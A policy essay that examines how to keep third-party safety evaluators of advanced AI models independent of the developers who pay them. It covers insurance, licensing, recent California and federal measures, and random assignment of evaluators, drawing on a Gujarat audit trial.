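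An insurer also ignores any harm above the policy's limit. If a catastrophe causes $100 billion of damage and the policy pays $100 million, the insurer bears 0.1% of the loss. It pays nothing for harm for which no court would hold the developer liable. Koivula and Tlaie therefore argue that insurance needs strong liability laws to work. They add that AI risks are systemic and global, unlike car accidents. A flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

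Insurers may respond to such risks by excluding AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests for exclusions quickly. They also want governments that buy AI services to require the developer to have explicit cover for AI risks.

Even then, developers could shop for insurers as they shop for evaluators. An insurer that insisted on a strict evaluator might lose the customer to another insurer that accepted a lenient report. This is less likely if the lenient insurer expects to pay large claims.

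### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license private evaluators, which it calls independent verification organisations. Under the framework it introduced in June 2025, these organisations would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour.

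Licensing keeps out unskilled evaluators and gives the rest a licence they don't want to lose. But the developer may still choose and pay the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors and New York's garages could lose their certificates, yet leniency persisted in both places because the authorities didn't catch enough of it.

A licence is therefore only as reliable as the checks behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It could also repeat a random share of evaluations and publish how often it disagreed, which would add the checks that the Gujarat reforms included and a licence lacks.

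The supervisor might itself go easy on evaluators. It could hesitate to strike off one of the few organisations able to test advanced models, because developers would struggle to replace it. A fine or a suspension from one kind of test would be a more believable threat than closing the evaluator down.

### California's two laws

California has gone furthest with Fathom's idea. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a register of auditors. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, backed both bills, as did Anthropic and OpenAI.

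SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and no developer has to hire one. If a developer does hire one and is later sued over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

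Under the act, a verification organisation may take money from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that tie payment to the results. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and must report changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The act has no system for assigning evaluators, so a developer that wants an assessment can choose its own assessor. It also has no common fund and no requirement to repeat a sample of evaluators' work.

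The reference to market rates could lead to underpayment. In Gujarat the market rate was about $480, well below the cost of doing the work properly, and the trial paid nearly twice as much. If developers can shop for cheap and lenient assessments, the market rate for AI evaluations may also be too low. The agency could interpret "reasonable" as a rate that covers the cost of a careful search.

The ban on paying by results may forbid some of the better schemes. An evaluator that earns $60,000 for each planted flaw it reports is, in a sense, paid by results. So were Gujarat's auditors in the second year, when their pay depended on the accuracy of their readings. The agency should say whether the ban covers payments for accuracy as well as payments for a particular verdict.

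AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the act covers. Auditors will pay an annual fee to fund the act's administration, and anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

Registered auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Depending on how the state applies it, this rule could affect a company like Accenture, which has other business with a developer it evaluates. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the summary of the final act mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor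 who hopes to join a developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

### Other laws and promises

Illinois' SB 315 is stricter in that it makes yearly audits compulsory. This guarantees demand for evaluators, but a developer that hires its own auditor is still the auditor's client. The EU's Code of Practice also leaves signatories to arrange the independent evaluations it calls for. Unless further rules govern how evaluators are chosen, both could increase the number of evaluations without making evaluators less eager to please developers.

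Compulsory audits also need enforcement. In each year of the Gujarat trial, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group submitted no audit report, and many of those factories were not punished.

In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Verification organisations are a key provision of the bill, and CNBC reported that Fathom helped draft it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he had met one of the sponsors to support that provision, and has written that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement to state ones. The bill had not become law when CNBC described it in October. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

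OpenAI's support is politically useful because a law that developers accept is more likely to pass. But it doesn't show that the provision would make evaluators independent, since a developer could sincerely want licensed verifiers and still prefer to choose its own.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement that encourages each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC, it was still unclear in October who would fund these evaluators, what access they would get and to whom they would report. Under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", a company could apparently hire the most lenient evaluator it could find and still comply.

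### Could AI evaluators be assigned at random?

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the factories in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it had room for. But only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and not all of them can run the same tests. An expert in biological weapons cannot stand in for one who studies deceptive behaviour, so a draw for a particular test might include only two or three organisations.

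Having an outside body choose the evaluator keeps its main benefit even when the pool is small. In the earlier example, an adverse report cost an evaluator $400,000 because it made the developer less likely to renew the contract. If an outside body picks one of three evaluators at random for each job, each has a one-in-three chance of the next contract whatever it reported last time, so the penalty disappears. Even with only one qualified evaluator, part of this benefit could remain if someone other than the developer decided whether to rehire it. The random draw mainly prevents the outside body from playing favourites and the developer from knowing in advance which evaluator it will get.

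Letting developers object to particular evaluators does much more harm in a small pool. If one of three evaluators is lenient, a random draw selects it a third of the time. If the developer can first reject one of the strict evaluators, the chance rises to half. In a pool of 34 with one lenient evaluator, the same rejection would raise the chance only from 2.9% to 3.0%. The trial had 34 audit firms in its second year. Developers may have good reasons to object, such as an evaluator's work for a competitor, but the outside body should rule on each objection and publish how many it accepts.

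Finding enough evaluators is a harder problem. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each model were tested in three fields, the system would need 60 evaluations a year. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, and at that pace a team could do three evaluations a year. The system would therefore need 20 teams, or 120 specialists, which is more than twice METR's full-time staff. Repeating 20% of the evaluations would take another 24 people. Until the field grows, an outside body could reserve deep evaluations for a few models, chosen at random after developers have published their safety claims.

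Some tests also require security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues write that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas. But they warn against overestimating the need for clearance. Much biological risk testing, for instance, can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. A government institute could do the classified part itself and leave the rest to the draw.

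Whoever runs the draw would have to prepare well before a model is ready. Evaluators would need background checks and secure equipment, and each developer would have to sign the same access agreement with everyone in the pool. Otherwise a developer could still favor some evaluators by giving one full access and another only a few days with the finished model. Evaluators would also need a retainer to keep staff available, since a team that depends on being drawn can't predict its income.

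Independent back-checkers are also harder to find in AI. Gujarat used engineering colleges that didn't compete for the same audits, but the people best able to check an AI evaluator usually work for one of its few rivals. Two evaluators who regularly check each other may become lenient, or may exaggerate each other's mistakes to win work. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI would make better back-checkers because they have relevant expertise and don't compete for developers' contracts.

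Developers could try random assignment without waiting for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI already share an evaluator, METR. The two companies could agree on a list of three or four qualified organisations in one field, offer all of them the same access, pay a fixed fee into a common account and let a government institute assign evaluators from the list at random.
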